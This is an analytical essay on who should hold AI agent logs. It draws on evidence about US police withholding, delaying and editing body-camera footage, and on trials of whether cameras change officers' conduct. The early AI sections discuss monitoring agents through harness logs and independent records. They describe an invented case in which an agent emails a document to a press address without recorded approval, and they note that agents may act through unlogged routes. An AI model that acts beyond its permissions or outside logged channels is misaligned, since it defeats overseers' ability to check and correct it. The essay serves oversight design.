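# Who should hold the logs of AI agents? The evidence from withheld police body-camera footage

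## What does custody of a record mean, for a police camera and for an AI agent?

A body-worn camera is a video recorder that a police officer wears on the uniform. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending email or running code, with little human review of each step. Somebody may later need the camera's footage or the agent's log, which is a time-ordered record of its inputs, actions and results, to find out what happened. In the United States the police department usually keeps the footage, and the company that deploys an agent usually keeps the log.

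Custody means control over such a record. Whoever has full custody decides what goes into the record, stores it, can search, alter or delete it, and decides who sees it and when. The custodian is whoever holds the record and is responsible for preserving it. The monitored party is the person or organisation whose conduct the record exists to check. American police departments have been both custodian and monitored party for body-camera footage for more than a decade, long enough for outsiders to see how the arrangement works. Companies that run AI agents are now in much the same position, but have been for far less time.

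### Why US police departments bought cameras

In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an 18-year-old Black man. Police claimed self-defence and witnesses contradicted them, according to the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, and weeks of protest followed. Brown's family, advocates and some police leaders called for body cameras, hoping to restore trust. *Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Mateescu, Rosenblat and boyd, 2015) describes a demand for accountability and transparency that the NAACP Legal Defense Fund supported. The American Civil Liberties Union saw the cameras as a potential "win-win".

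President Obama responded on 1 December 2014 with a $263 million policing package, of which $75 million over three years would help states and localities buy 50,000 cameras and pay for storage. The aim was to build trust between the police and the communities they serve, according to the White House's *It's Not Just a Ferguson Problem, It's an American Problem* (2014). The announcement set no terms for who would control the footage.

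The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Local Police Departments, 2013* (2015) reports that 32 percent of local departments were already using at least some body cameras in the year before Ferguson. By 2016, 47 percent of state and local law enforcement agencies had acquired them, according to the bureau's *Body-Worn Cameras Acquired by Nearly Half of State and Local Law Enforcement* (2018). The main reasons departments gave included officer safety, better evidence and fewer civilian complaints. A department can get all of these benefits without showing the footage to anyone outside it.

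The Justice Department provided more than $184 million for cameras over the decade after Brown's death. *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 91.6 percent of the 699 agencies that replied had a camera programme. The true share may be lower, because only 28 percent of the agencies approached replied, and those without cameras had less reason to respond.

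### One recording, from the button to the public

Rules differ from state to state, but Chicago's are detailed enough to trace what happens to a single recording. The Chicago Police Department's *Body Worn Cameras* (2026), an order in force since 30 June 2026, sets out who does what. The example used here is a street stop in which an officer uses force.

For most of a shift the camera is in buffering mode, filming without sound and saving nothing permanently. When approaching the person, the officer must double-press a button to start permanent recording. The camera also keeps the previous 120 seconds of silent video. Recording is mandatory for law-enforcement activity, with some exceptions under Illinois's body-camera statute, *50 ILCS 706/10-20*. For instance, the officer must generally switch the camera off if a crime victim asks. Legislators and the department make the rule, but recording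 starts only if the officer presses the button. An officer who starts late or stops early has to state the reason on the recording and tell a supervisor. Cameras that start automatically are rare. Henry and colleagues found them at eight of the 640 agencies that had a body-camera programme.

At the end of the shift the officer docks the camera and the footage uploads to Axon Evidence, the manufacturer's online store. The NYPD's *Evidence Audit Trail* (2023), a New York court exhibit, records what happened to one video. The system uploaded the file, deleted the copy on the camera and computed a checksum. A checksum is a hash, a short value computed from data that changes if the data change. The system later computed it again to check that the file had not changed. From then on it logged every viewing, first by a sergeant and then by the officer.

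Axon arranges the storage but has little control over the footage. Under Axon's standard contract, the *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement*, the customer owns the footage and is "solely responsible for uploading, sharing, managing, and deleting" it. Axon chooses the data centres, which must be in the United States for American customers, and may open footage only for limited purposes such as troubleshooting. About 72 percent of the agencies in the 2025 survey use a third party's cloud in this way, and most of the others run their own storage.

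Somebody then has to label the video so that others can find it. In Chicago, software tries each day to match new recordings to event numbers in the police dispatch system, and officers match the rest by hand. In the New York example, the officer typed in labels for arrest, car stop and summons, and added a note about the video's content. The scheduled deletion date changed three times under the same officer's account. Nationally, 86.7 percent of agencies with cameras require officers to tag footage by type of incident, and in most of them tagging is entirely manual.

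How long the video lasts depends on those labels and on flags. Illinois requires the department or its vendor to keep every recording for 90 days and then destroy it, unless someone has flagged the encounter. A flag protects the recording for at least two more years. The office that runs the cameras' technology flags stops and arrests, the officer's supervisor flags uses of force, and the department's internal affairs bureau flags anything that has drawn a complaint. Officers may also flag their own recordings, as may outside investigators with legal authority. The street stop in this example should therefore survive, but a complaint on day 100 would come too late to save a recording that nobody had flagged.

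Inside the department, a lieutenant reviews one randomly chosen recording on each watch. Officers may watch their own footage before writing a report, but not after a shooting, after force that caused great bodily harm, or when a misconduct investigation is the reason for the report. Investigators from the Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA), a city agency outside the department that investigates complaints against officers, can also view footage. The technology office decides what COPA investigators' clearance covers.

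Release is the last step. The department owns the footage, and nobody may share it outside the department without authorisation from the superintendent, who heads the department, or a deputy appointed for the purpose. There are two large exceptions. City policy makes COPA responsible for releasing recordings of certain kinds of incident. State law also opens some footage to public-records requests, including most recordings flagged for force or arrest, and gives the person filmed a right to ask for a copy. Rules differ elsewhere. Seattle's policy calls for release within 72 hours of a critical incident, California law allows 45 days, and in North Carolina the public needs a court order.

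### One email, from the model to the log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case that is a good counterpart to the police camera. A firm uses a document agent that is allowed to read and summarise one folder of files and to email documents. The firm is the operator, the organisation that uses the agent, which EU law calls the deployer. The provider is the company that developed the AI system or the model inside it.

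The model sends an email by producing text that includes a structured request to use an email tool, with the recipient and attachment filled in. The software that runs the agent, known as the harness, passes the request to the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. The harness usually writes the log too. The log entry for one email in March 2026 contains a reference number, the agent's version, the user's account, the tool, the recipient, a hash of the attachment, the time and the number of the permission under which the agent acted.

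Two other systems logged entries about the same email. The firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, had logged three seconds earlier that a signed-in user approved this attachment for this recipient. The mail gateway, which all the firm's external email must pass through, logged the delivery one second afterwards, along with a hash of the attachment it computed itself. The entries match, so there is good reason to believe that the email went to the recipient named in the agent's log and that someone had approved it.

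Two days later the agent emailed a document to an outside press address. Its log contains a confirmation click in the agent's own chat window, but the authorization server has no permission on file. A reader with only the agent's log would probably conclude, wrongly, that a person had approved the email in the way the firm's policy requires.

The gateway's log is an independent record, meaning one written by a party or system that the monitored party does not control. Its independence depends on who is being audited. Zhao treats the agent and the team running it as the audited party, and other teams run the gateway and the server. If a client suspects the whole firm, that firm supplies all the evidence. The operator provides the agent's log, its identity team exports the permissions, and its IT department exports the deliveries.

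Many agents have no second record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen deployed agent frameworks and found none in which a second party confirms what the harness writes. Thirteen kept nothing an outsider could check. In one ordinary run of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, a ledger outside the harness captured four messages, but the harness's own record held only the last two.

More than one company can decide what an agent's log contains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the design of logging to the agent's developer and calls for recording inputs, tool calls, outcomes and plans the agent rejected. The deployer is responsible for configuring the log for its setting and protecting it. A provider that hosts the model on its own servers also handles the text going in and out and can keep a copy, but that copy would not prove, for example, that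 an email the agent sent had arrived.

### The powers that custody bundles together

| Power | Footage in Chicago | Log of the firm's document agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is recorded | State law and department rules; the officer presses the button | The developer builds the logging; the operator configures it |
| Storing | Axon, under contract | The operator |
| Altering or deleting | The department, within limits set by state law | The operator |
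| Searching | Department staff, and COPA investigators with clearance | The operator's staff |
| Granting access | The technology office for viewing; the superintendent for copies outside | The operator |
| Choosing the time of release | The department; COPA for certain incidents; public-records law for some requests | The operator, unless a court or regulator intervenes |

Different parties can easily hold these powers, and storage may matter least. Axon stores the files of thousands of officers but cannot publish any of them on its own authority. Moving an agent's log to an outside cloud company on the same terms would still leave every decision about it with the operator.

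Altering and deleting records get the most technical attention. Illinois bars officers and their supervisors from editing the officer's recordings, and checksums reveal tampering with a stored file. Engineers can link the entries in an agent's log with a hash chain to reveal later edits. None of these measures helps if the officer started recording late or the harness never wrote the entry.

Searching the records is an easily overlooked part of custody. Henry and colleagues note that departments produce more video than their staff can watch, so staff review only encounters of interest and a few chosen at random. Whoever chooses the encounters largely determines what anyone will find. Agent logs are text, which makes them easier to search if they contain the necessary fields. In Zhao's case, the agent's entry for another email lacks the reference number that would link it to other records,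 and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so nobody can now establish whether a person approved that email.

Whoever controls the release of footage can shape the story without tampering with the recording. In September 2017, New York officers shot and killed Miguel Richards in his bedroom, where he had been standing still with a small folding knife. It was the first killing by the city's police to be caught on a body camera. *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (Umansky and Farooq, 2023) reports that a week later the department posted its own compilation of footage from four officers' cameras, and the commissioner told staff that deadly force is sometimes "unavoidable". Richards's father watched footage at the district attorney's office and did not think it showed that the shooting was unavoidable. He later learned that the department had not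 released all of the footage.

The monitored parties in that case were the officers who fired and the department that trained them and would have to answer for them. Their interests usually overlap, though a department can decide to stop defending an officer. With an AI agent, there are three monitored parties: the agent, the operator that chose its task and permissions, and the provider of the model. An agent normally has no record button that it could fail to press, although it may be able to act by a route that the harness does not log. If a confidential document reaches the wrong inbox, the operator can blame the model and the provider can blame the set-up. The operator holds most of the evidence that would settle the dispute, and the client whose document it was holds none.

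How much is a record worth when the monitored party has some or all of these powers? Chicago's police department has most of them, but a statute limits deletion and an oversight agency can release some footage itself. The firm in Zhao's case has nearly all six, and would have all of them if it had also written the harness.

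## How often do police withhold, delay or edit body-camera footage?

American law enforcement officers killed at least 1,201 people in 2022, according to the research group Mapping Police Violence. ProPublica examined what happened to any footage of the 101 deaths from June of that year, which involved 131 agencies in 34 states. The reporters chose a month far enough in the past that investigations should have ended. They checked whether video existed and whether the authorities or the family had released it, then filed public-records requests for any video that had not been released.

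| What became of the footage | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Authorities or family had already released it | 33 |
| Agency refused the request or never answered | 26 |
| Agency offered it for a fee | 14 |
| Agency gave it free on request | 6 |
| Reporters could not confirm that video existed | 22 |

More than a year after the deaths, the public could see footage of 33 of the 79 killings with confirmed video, or 42 percent. ProPublica's requests raised the number available free of charge to 39, about half. In a third of the cases, ProPublica requested footage and received none.

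The 42 percent figure counts a video as released even if the department published only excerpts, and police videos often open with an officer's introduction, followed by edited and redacted footage. In 14 of the deaths, departments released footage because a law or policy required it. If those 14 are all among the first 33, footage had come out in only 19 of the other 65 cases, or 29 percent.

The survey covered a whole month of killings, so the reporters cannot have picked only the scandals. But the number of cases is small. If June 2022 were a random sample of the killings of that period, the true release rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 53 percent. The survey also covers only deaths. Footage of a broken arm or an unlawful search attracts fewer reporters and lawyers, so the public may well see less of it, but the survey did not measure this. The figures also do not distinguish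 departments that hid misconduct from those that obeyed a restrictive state law.

New York City's police are supposed to release video within 30 days of what the department calls a critical incident. ProPublica's 2023 review found 380 such incidents since the policy began. The department had released video of 64, or 17 percent, and had met that deadline twice. A spokesperson cited privacy, local laws and unspecified department policies. Philadelphia signed a $12.5 million body-camera contract in 2017, and its officers went on to kill at least 27 people. Video of two of those deaths was public by 2023. Philadelphia's police still very rarely release footage and have no policy on when to do so, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE will release body camera video only when seen in the agency's 'best interests'* (2026).

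The evidence from 2026 consists mostly of individual disputes. In November, a family in Henry County, Georgia, was demanding footage of the police shooting of 16-year-old Tyrie Howse, according to Black Information Network's *Family Demands Bodycam Footage After 16-Year-Old Fatally Shot By Police* (2026). Journalists seldom write about families who get footage promptly, so these stories cannot show whether the release rate has changed since 2022. They are more useful for showing how police withhold footage.

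### Ways of withholding

Sometimes there is no body-camera footage to release. In July 2026 officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests people for deportation, shot and killed Lorenzo Salgado Araujo, a homebuilder driving to work in Houston. Days later an ICE officer killed Joan Sebastián Durán Guerrero, a 25-year-old motorist in Biddeford, Maine. None of the officers wore a camera. ICE's parent department accused Salgado Araujo of trying to run over an agent, according to Connecticut Public's *DHS pledged body cams for all immigration agents* (2026). His family questioned the official account and called for evidence, WOKV reported, but few photographs or videos had emerged. In Maine the closest thing to an objective record was grainy security-camera footage, according to *Local Police Figured Out Body Cameras Years Ago. Why Hasn't ICE?* (2026) from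 the think tank R Street Institute.

Lack of money cannot fully explain why many ICE officers had no cameras. The administration blamed Democrats for delaying the funds, which Democrats dispute. But ICE began testing cameras in 2021 and still had only 3,000 for 13,000 officers in February 2026, according to NPR's *ICE says it has enough body cameras now*. By then, President Trump had rescinded the order that required federal officers to wear cameras, and his administration had urged Congress to cut the funding, as The Jerusalem Post reported. ICE received $75 billion in 2025 but bought no cameras. It then spent $30.9 million on them in July 2026, starting the day after the Maine shooting. By September, ICE said it had enough for every officer, though its rule calls for only one camera on each arrest team.

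An agency can therefore decide what gets recorded long before any officer has to turn on a camera. The same can be true of local police. No body-camera footage exists of a fatal police shooting in Madison, Wisconsin, according to ABC News' *No bodycam footage in fatal Madison police shooting* (2026). Investigators there had bystanders' videos, which investigators in Houston largely lacked.

Police departments may refuse to show footage they have. Early on 8 July 2018, police in Montgomery, Alabama, answered a call about an intruder in a house that Joseph Pettaway, 53, had been helping to renovate. An officer sent in a dog, which bit Pettaway for about two minutes as he lay under a bed, and he died. The police told reporters that a suspected burglar had died at the scene. They called the footage confidential and refused to show it to the family, even after a grand jury declined to indict the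 officers. The family sued. In August 2020, the state law enforcement agency gave them the video on condition that they show it to nobody else.

A transcript in the court file indicates what the recording contains. Department policy required three loud warnings before a dog entered a home. The handler said something that the people around him could not make out, and released the dog less than a second later. Afterwards he photographed the unconscious man and said "awesome". The public can read all this, but Montgomery refused ProPublica's 2023 request for the video.

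Delaying the release of footage can have much the same effect as refusing to release it. Ronald Greene died in May 2019 after Louisiana state troopers caught him following a car chase. Relatives say troopers first told them that he had died in a crash. The public saw no footage until May 2021, when the Associated Press obtained and published video of troopers stunning, punching and dragging him. For those two years, people outside the investigation had little evidence they could use to check the police account.

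Prosecutors in Minnesota also had to wait for body-camera footage. Federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, and shot and wounded a third person, Julio Sosa-Celis. The Hennepin County Attorney's Office (2026) announced that state and county officials had asked a federal court on the evening of Pretti's death to stop federal agencies from destroying evidence. The state sued again in March to obtain the evidence. MPR News' *Feds turn over evidence in ICE shootings* (2026) reports that the agencies handed over body-camera footage, statements and Good's car only in July, about six months after the shootings. It is not clear why the government changed course.

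Without waiting for the footage to come out, the administration first described Pretti as attacking officers or threatening them with a weapon. OPB's *Internal review contradicts White House narrative of Pretti's death* (2026) reports that an internal assessment by Customs and Border Protection, which drew on the officers' cameras, mentioned neither an attack nor a threat. Congressional sources shared the assessment with reporters within days, but the agency had still not published the footage in August.

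Editing is harder to spot, because the public does receive a video. In 2017, New York's police posted a compilation of footage of the killing of Miguel Richards and introduced it as a way of seeing the event "as a totality", although they had left footage out. The commissioner wrote to officers that releases like this one would "help firmly establish your restraint in the use of force", Umansky and Farooq report. A compilation is a new file, so the original recordings stay unaltered in the archive and their checksums still match. No technical test of those recordings would reveal what the public version omits.

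In Raleigh, North Carolina, police killed Daniel Turcios in January 2023 after a traffic accident. They described him as high on drugs and threatening them with a knife, and released an edited video that supported this. After public pressure, they released the full video and a toxicology report. Dawn Blagrove, a lawyer whose organisation helps families get footage, told ProPublica that the fuller material showed something very different, with officers chasing a man and shooting him in front of his family. Blagrove is an advocate, and the police may read the video differently, but outsiders could not debate what it showed while only the edited version was available.

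A family can also suspect editing without being able to prove it. Indianapolis police killed 21-year-old Dalys Jett in July 2026 after he allegedly shot at them. His relatives complained that the police had not shown them the full footage and that they had yet to see video proof of him using his gun, according to KRNB's *Family of Dalys Jett Says They Weren't Shown Full Bodycam* (2026). The missing portion might fully support the police, but the family can't tell without seeing it.

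The last obstacle is price. The 14 agencies or groups of agencies that offered ProPublica footage for a fee asked for between $19 (Lowndes County, Georgia) and nearly $16,000 (Hillsborough County, Florida). Blurring faces and removing private details takes staff time, so a fee doesn't necessarily show bad faith, but for most families a $16,000 fee has the same effect as a refusal. Going to court also costs money, unless someone else pays for the lawyer. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *RCFP attorneys are fighting (and winning) legal battles* describes cases in Colorado, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Tennessee in which its lawyers, who work for free, got footage for local journalists. These successes suggest that some refusals have a weak legal basis and stand mainly because few people can afford to challenge them.

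### Laws that permit withholding

In 2023, police departments in some states could legally withhold body-camera footage from the public.

In North Carolina, the court-order rule applies even to the family of the person killed, who must petition a judge for a copy of the footage. Relatives may ask to watch it at a police station instead. Police chiefs and prosecutors can sit in the room with them, possibly along with the officers involved in the killing, and the police can choose which parts to show based on their own reading of the statute. The law gives the final decision to a judge, who has no stake in the matter, but the family, not the department, has to start a court case to get that decision.

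Alabama's legislature adopted the North Carolina law almost word for word in June 2023. Families can now formally request a viewing, but the police can refuse without a detailed explanation, and the law gives journalists and the public no way to request one. The law did little for the family of Jawan Dallas, who died in Mobile that July after officers shocked him with a stun gun. His relatives saw the video only after a grand jury had cleared the officers, and they are not allowed to show it to anyone else. They said Dallas seemed cooperative in it and could be heard saying that he could not breathe.

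Kansas treats footage as confidential by default. Families may view it within 20 days of asking, but the police need not release it to anyone else. In June 2022 officers in Topeka shot Christopher Kelley, a Marine veteran in a mental health crisis who was holding a knife. The district attorney cleared them, finding that Kelley had raised the knife and charged. The family's lawyer, who has watched the video, says Kelley was running for a gap between the officers. The city refused to release the video, saying that publication "is not in the public's interest", so the public cannot check either account against the recording.

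After Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled that body-camera footage was a public record, the legislature restricted access in 2017 with a law known as Act 22. People must now deliver requests in person or by certified mail within 60 days of the incident. Police and prosecutors have wide discretion to withhold anything they regard as evidence. The deadline is especially hard to meet because a family may need more than two months just to learn that a recording exists.

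The police helped shape several of these laws. Juandalynn Givan, an Alabama legislator, introduced a bill after police killed Emantic Bradford Jr. in 2018. It would have let families see footage before an investigation ended and let departments publish it. Police chiefs, sheriffs and district attorneys called the Republican chair of the public safety committee, a former assistant police chief, to ask him to stop the bill, and he never brought it up for discussion. A later version failed in 2021, and the bill that finally passed no longer provided for public access. In North Carolina, the sheriffs' association blocked reforms after 2020, and in Kansas, police lobbying has prevented changes since 2015. So a law that appears to take the decision away from police departments may still reflect what they wanted.

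Under ICE's own policy, a committee of senior officials and lawyers reviews footage of a death or serious injury and recommends whether to publish it promptly. Release within 72 hours requires a finding that it is "in the best interests of the agency". The director may block or delay release indefinitely for "specific and compelling circumstances", which the policy does not define. Christopher Schneider, a sociologist who studies police cameras, said that some agencies routinely release footage selectively, but few policies provide for it so plainly. ICE's acting director said that the restrictions protect investigations and privacy and match federal practice. He also accused reporters of confusing one provision with the agency's wider power to release footage. The Associated Press responded in *ICE says it expects to equip every field officer with body cameras* (2026) that its reporting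 concerned deaths and serious injuries, the cases the provision covers.

### The reasons departments give

Eleven departments in the June 2022 survey told ProPublica that they could not release footage while an incident was under investigation. One sensible reason is that witnesses who have seen a video may describe it instead of what they remember, and a suspect can fit a statement to it. But departments do not apply this principle evenly. Chicago, for example, lets officers watch their own footage before writing most reports.

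Places that publish quickly give some idea of how much harm early release does. A city law requires Akron, Ohio, to publish footage within a week. Akron officers shot Jayland Walker 46 times in under ten seconds on 27 June 2022, and the city released video from eight officers. A grand jury still heard the case, and decided the following April not to indict. The deadlines in Seattle's 72-hour policy and California's 45-day law also pass well before many investigations end; Givan notes that a grand jury may not meet for six or eight months. Departments that call early release impossible therefore have to explain why other departments manage it, although these examples don't rule out harm to a particular investigation and no one has run a controlled comparison.

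An open investigation should also stop being a reason to withhold footage once it ends, but the footage often stays secret. Topeka kept refusing to release it after the district attorney had cleared the officers who shot Kelley. Montgomery was still refusing almost five years after the grand jury's decision on Pettaway. *Family of Wilmington man shot by police demands release of body camera* (Smelser, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a family in Wilmington, North Carolina, was demanding footage of a shooting more than two months old, although prosecutors had already decided against charges.

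Montgomery also argued that publishing the Pettaway video would prejudice a future jury, and the court agreed. Pretrial publicity can do that, but the criminal case was over. The jury would be hearing the family's lawsuit against the handler and the city, so the city was asking for secrecy in a case where it was a defendant. In Memphis, by contrast, the authorities released video of officers beating Tyre Nichols within weeks of his death in January 2023, and prosecuted five of the officers. Court orders then kept much of the remaining material closed until November, when a judge lifted them and the city and county released 21 more hours of recordings. In some of these, the officers seemed unsure why they had stopped Nichols. A judge can thus protect a trial without leaving the timing of release to the police, though the public waited most of a year for material that put the first videos in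 context.

Privacy is probably the strongest reason for withholding or editing footage. Officers film inside homes and at the worst moments of people's lives, and a bystander may have good cause to stay off the internet. Pettaway's mother could not bring herself to watch the recording of her son's death. These are reasons to redact footage and to give weight to the wishes of the people filmed. But privacy is a weak reason for a department to withhold footage when the dead person's family is asking for it to be published. Some privacy rules mainly protect the officers being monitored. ICE, for example, will remove officers' faces, names and badge numbers from whatever it releases.

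Montgomery also told the court that the images "could lead to civil unrest". That fear has some basis, since the Walker videos set off protests in Akron, though the protests over the Nichols videos were largely peaceful. Givan argues that secrecy causes the unrest, because people begin to suspect a department that keeps refusing to release video. Neither claim has much evidence beyond a few cities. The city's argument also grows stronger as the conduct on the video gets worse, so it would hide the recordings that the public has most reason to see.

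Tom Homan, the White House official in charge of border policy, says that cameras "exonerate more law enforcement than they convict" (NOTUS, *Border Czar Says ICE Agents Will Wear Body Cams 'Whenever Possible'*). That may be true, but the public cannot check it from footage the agencies select. Suppose 80 of an agency's 100 shootings look justified on video and 20 do not. If the agency publishes the 80 within three days and withholds the rest, every video the public sees will exonerate an officer. The public would also see only exonerating videos if the split were 50–50. Viewers might guess that the withheld shootings look unjustified, but they cannot be sure, because agencies also withhold footage for ordinary legal reasons.

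Damaging footage is sometimes released. In October 2026 the Mississippi Bureau of Investigation, a state investigative agency, released video of the police shooting that killed one-year-old Kohen Wiley in a Walmart parking lot (ABC News, *Body-camera footage released in police shooting of Miss. 1-year-old Kohen Wiley*, 2026). The video showed that the officer was not in danger when he fired the fatal shots, according to *Bodycam* (Segura and Balko, 2026).

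New York's police released footage quickly in a case the same month. ICE officers shot Oscar Belgal in the neck in Manhattan on 8 October, and city officers drove him to hospital. Feuerherd (2026) reports in *NYPD rushed man shot by ICE to hospital in police SUV* that the department published its officers' footage the next day. Wang (2026) reports in *NYPD Releases ICE Shooting Bodycam Footage* that the video did not capture the shooting and that calls grew for ICE to release its own. The city's officers had not fired and the footage showed them helping a wounded man, so few of the usual legal objections applied and publishing carried no risk for the department.

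## Do cameras change police conduct when police control the footage?

Cameras could improve policing even if the public never saw any footage, because officers and the people they deal with might restrain themselves when they know a camera is running. Researchers have tested this idea since 2012, and the results have been disappointing on average.

### How a camera might deter

The theory is that people break rules less often when they expect to get caught. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) adds that people tend to follow social norms when they know someone is watching.

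A camera will deter an officer who is tempted to hit a man in handcuffs only if he expects it to record the blow, expects somebody with the power to act to watch the recording, and expects that person to punish him. The chance of punishment he expects is the product of these three probabilities. As an invented example, suppose he thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the camera records the blow, a 5 percent chance that a superior or investigator then watches, and a 20 percent chance that watching leads to punishment. He then expects punishment less than one time in a hundred. Perfect recording would barely change that, but raising the chance of viewing to 50 percent would make punishment ten times as likely. The chance of viewing is much higher after a killing, but most uses of force are not killings.

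A department with custody of the footage can weaken every step. It may let officers choose when to record, and it decides how much footage to review and who else may see it. Punishing officers is a separate power, but people outside the department who can't see a video can't object that the punishment was too light.

Minneapolis police did not punish Derek Chauvin for violence that body cameras recorded. Three years before he murdered George Floyd, the cameras filmed him kneeling on other people's necks, including that of a 14-year-old Black boy whom he also hit on the head with a flashlight. ProPublica reports that Chauvin's supervisor had access to the footage and cleared him. The department released the footage only after a judge ordered it to, years after Floyd's murder.

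Some of the Memphis officers who beat Tyre Nichols in January 2023 knew that their cameras were on. Eric Umansky, who investigated police cameras for ProPublica, suggested why this did not stop them in an interview with Brangham and Cuevas, *Why the promise of police body cameras is falling well short*. Memphis hardly ever released footage, he said, so the officers had little reason to think that outsiders would see it. He described the release of the Nichols footage as an extraordinary exception.

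His explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about what the officers were thinking. They may have lost their tempers, or assumed that their superiors would regard the beating as a lawful arrest. The case proves that a running camera sometimes fails to restrain officers. We can't infer much from it about how often cameras do restrain them, because the beatings that cameras prevent are not reported.

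A camera might also calm the person facing the officer, and that effect would not depend on who holds the footage. But people have to notice the camera first, and in several surveys most could not remember whether the officer had worn one. Ariel's *Behind the yellow sticker* describes a six-month randomised trial in Miami Beach that used yellow markings to make cameras easier to notice. According to the trade site Police1, the markings did not reduce force and may have increased it. A later analysis of the footage, *Body-worn camera footage analysis of use of force encounters* (2026), found that officers with marked cameras had more opportunities to treat people in ways those people would see as fair, but did not take them.

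### What the trials found

The first randomised trial of body cameras took place in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people, and lasted a year from February 2012. All 54 of the department's frontline officers took part. Researchers randomly assigned 988 patrol shifts, a week at a time, to have cameras or not. On shifts with cameras, officers had to film every encounter except those involving informants or sexual assaults of minors. Officers reported 8 uses of force on shifts with cameras and 17 on shifts without them.

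The apparent halving in the use of force rests on only 25 incidents. In the researchers' main model, the rate of force without cameras was 2.08 times the rate with them. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.91 to 4.78, so the trial could not rule out that cameras had no effect. The difference was statistically significant in a second calculation, based on force per 1,000 contacts with the public.

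Complaints against Rialto's officers fell from 24 in the year before the trial to three during it. That comparison was not randomised, and two of the three complaints concerned camera shifts. Use of force also fell across the department, from 67 incidents to 25, including on shifts without cameras. The same officers worked both kinds of shift, so they may have carried new habits from camera shifts to the others, or something else may have changed in Rialto that year.

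Rialto's officers were also under unusual scrutiny, because both their chief and a university team were checking whether they recorded. The researchers had full access to the footage and compared the hours of video with the shift schedule. The chief, William Farrar, was one of the researchers and could discipline officers.

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, found no benefit in a much larger trial in Washington, DC. As the city's police introduced cameras in 2015 and 2016, the researchers randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear them and 1,035 to go without. They followed the officers for at least seven months, using official records of force, complaints, arrests and prosecutions. The force figures came from officers' own reports. The complaint figures included complaints the public made to the department and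 to an independent office.

The researchers' best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers. The standard error was 87, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints rose by an estimated 57 per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on use of force, complaints or anything else they measured.

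Officers' failure to record can't easily explain this result. Officers with cameras each uploaded about 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for officers in the control group. On 98 percent of days in 2016, the department averaged at least one video for every call that a camera-wearing officer attended.

Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, combined 30 studies, two-thirds of them randomised. Officers with cameras used force 6.8 percent less often, with a confidence interval from 19.5 percent less to 7.9 percent more. They drew 16.6 percent fewer complaints, and here the interval, from 30 to 0.7 percent fewer, only just excluded no effect. Individual cities differed widely. Officers with cameras in Las Vegas used less force and drew fewer complaints, but also made more arrests and issued more citations, according to the Policing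 Project's *Do Body-Worn Cameras Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?*

Complaints and recorded force are both imperfect measures of police conduct. Complaints may fall because officers behave better, or because people decide that the video would not support their complaint. Force figures usually depend on officers' own reports, and an officer who knows that a shove is on video has more reason to report it. Cameras could therefore reduce actual force while recorded force stays the same.

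More recent findings are broadly similar. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of which concerned cameras. Force was 11 percent lower and complaints 18 percent lower after the reforms, but neither result was statistically significant. The figures also cover training and other reforms, so they do not isolate the effect of cameras. On the evidence so far, cameras probably reduce complaints somewhat. If they reduce force at all, the average reduction is probably small.

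### When officers choose what to record

A small average effect can hide large differences between departments. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) covers ten trials with 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. As in Rialto, the researchers randomly assigned shifts to have cameras or not. Officers on camera shifts had to start recording whenever they left the car to deal with the public, and to tell people about the camera. On average across the ten sites, cameras had no effect on force.

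But officers at most sites did not follow these rules. Some departments told the researchers that they had let officers decide when to record. The researchers also checked data from the cameras and counted a breach if a camera shift produced no footage or a camera-free shift produced a minute or more. They then split the sites into three groups.

| What officers did | Sites | Officers | Force on camera shifts, compared with camera-free shifts |
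|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules on both kinds of shift | 3 | 160 | 37 percent lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, but followed the rules on camera-free shifts | 3 | 315 | 71 percent higher |
| Used their own discretion on both kinds of shift | 4 | 1,647 | No difference |

This evidence for taking the decision to record away from officers is weaker than it looks, because researchers randomised which shifts had cameras but not which departments let officers choose when to record. A department whose officers follow a research protocol may also supervise them more closely, and cameras may work better there for that reason. The encouraging result also comes from only 160 officers, 45 of them at two very small sites.

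The 71 percent increase is also hard to interpret. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers switch on their cameras when an encounter is already turning violent, and that switching them on then may provoke the other person. Late recording alone cannot explain the increase if the researchers counted all force used during camera shifts, recorded or not. Provocation could explain it, and so could more honest reporting by officers with cameras. The researchers also measured force per arrest, so the rate would rise if cameras led officers to make fewer arrests while using the same amount of force.

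Lum and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger set of studies. Officers with cameras used 22 percent more force where they had wide discretion and 16 percent less where they had little or none. The trend was statistically significant, although neither figure was on its own. The review's 30 studies include the ten trials, so the two findings rest partly on the same evidence.

*Hands Off* (Moreno 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, compared police departments before and after they adopted a device that automatically turns on the camera when an officer draws a weapon. Use of force fell by 36 to 44 percent, while ordinary cameras had no significant effect. Arrests did not change, so officers do not seem to have simply done less police work. However, the departments chose when to buy the device and may have tightened other rules at the same time. They uploaded 52 to 95 percent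 more videos per encounter, which seems a large increase for a device that reacts only to drawn weapons.

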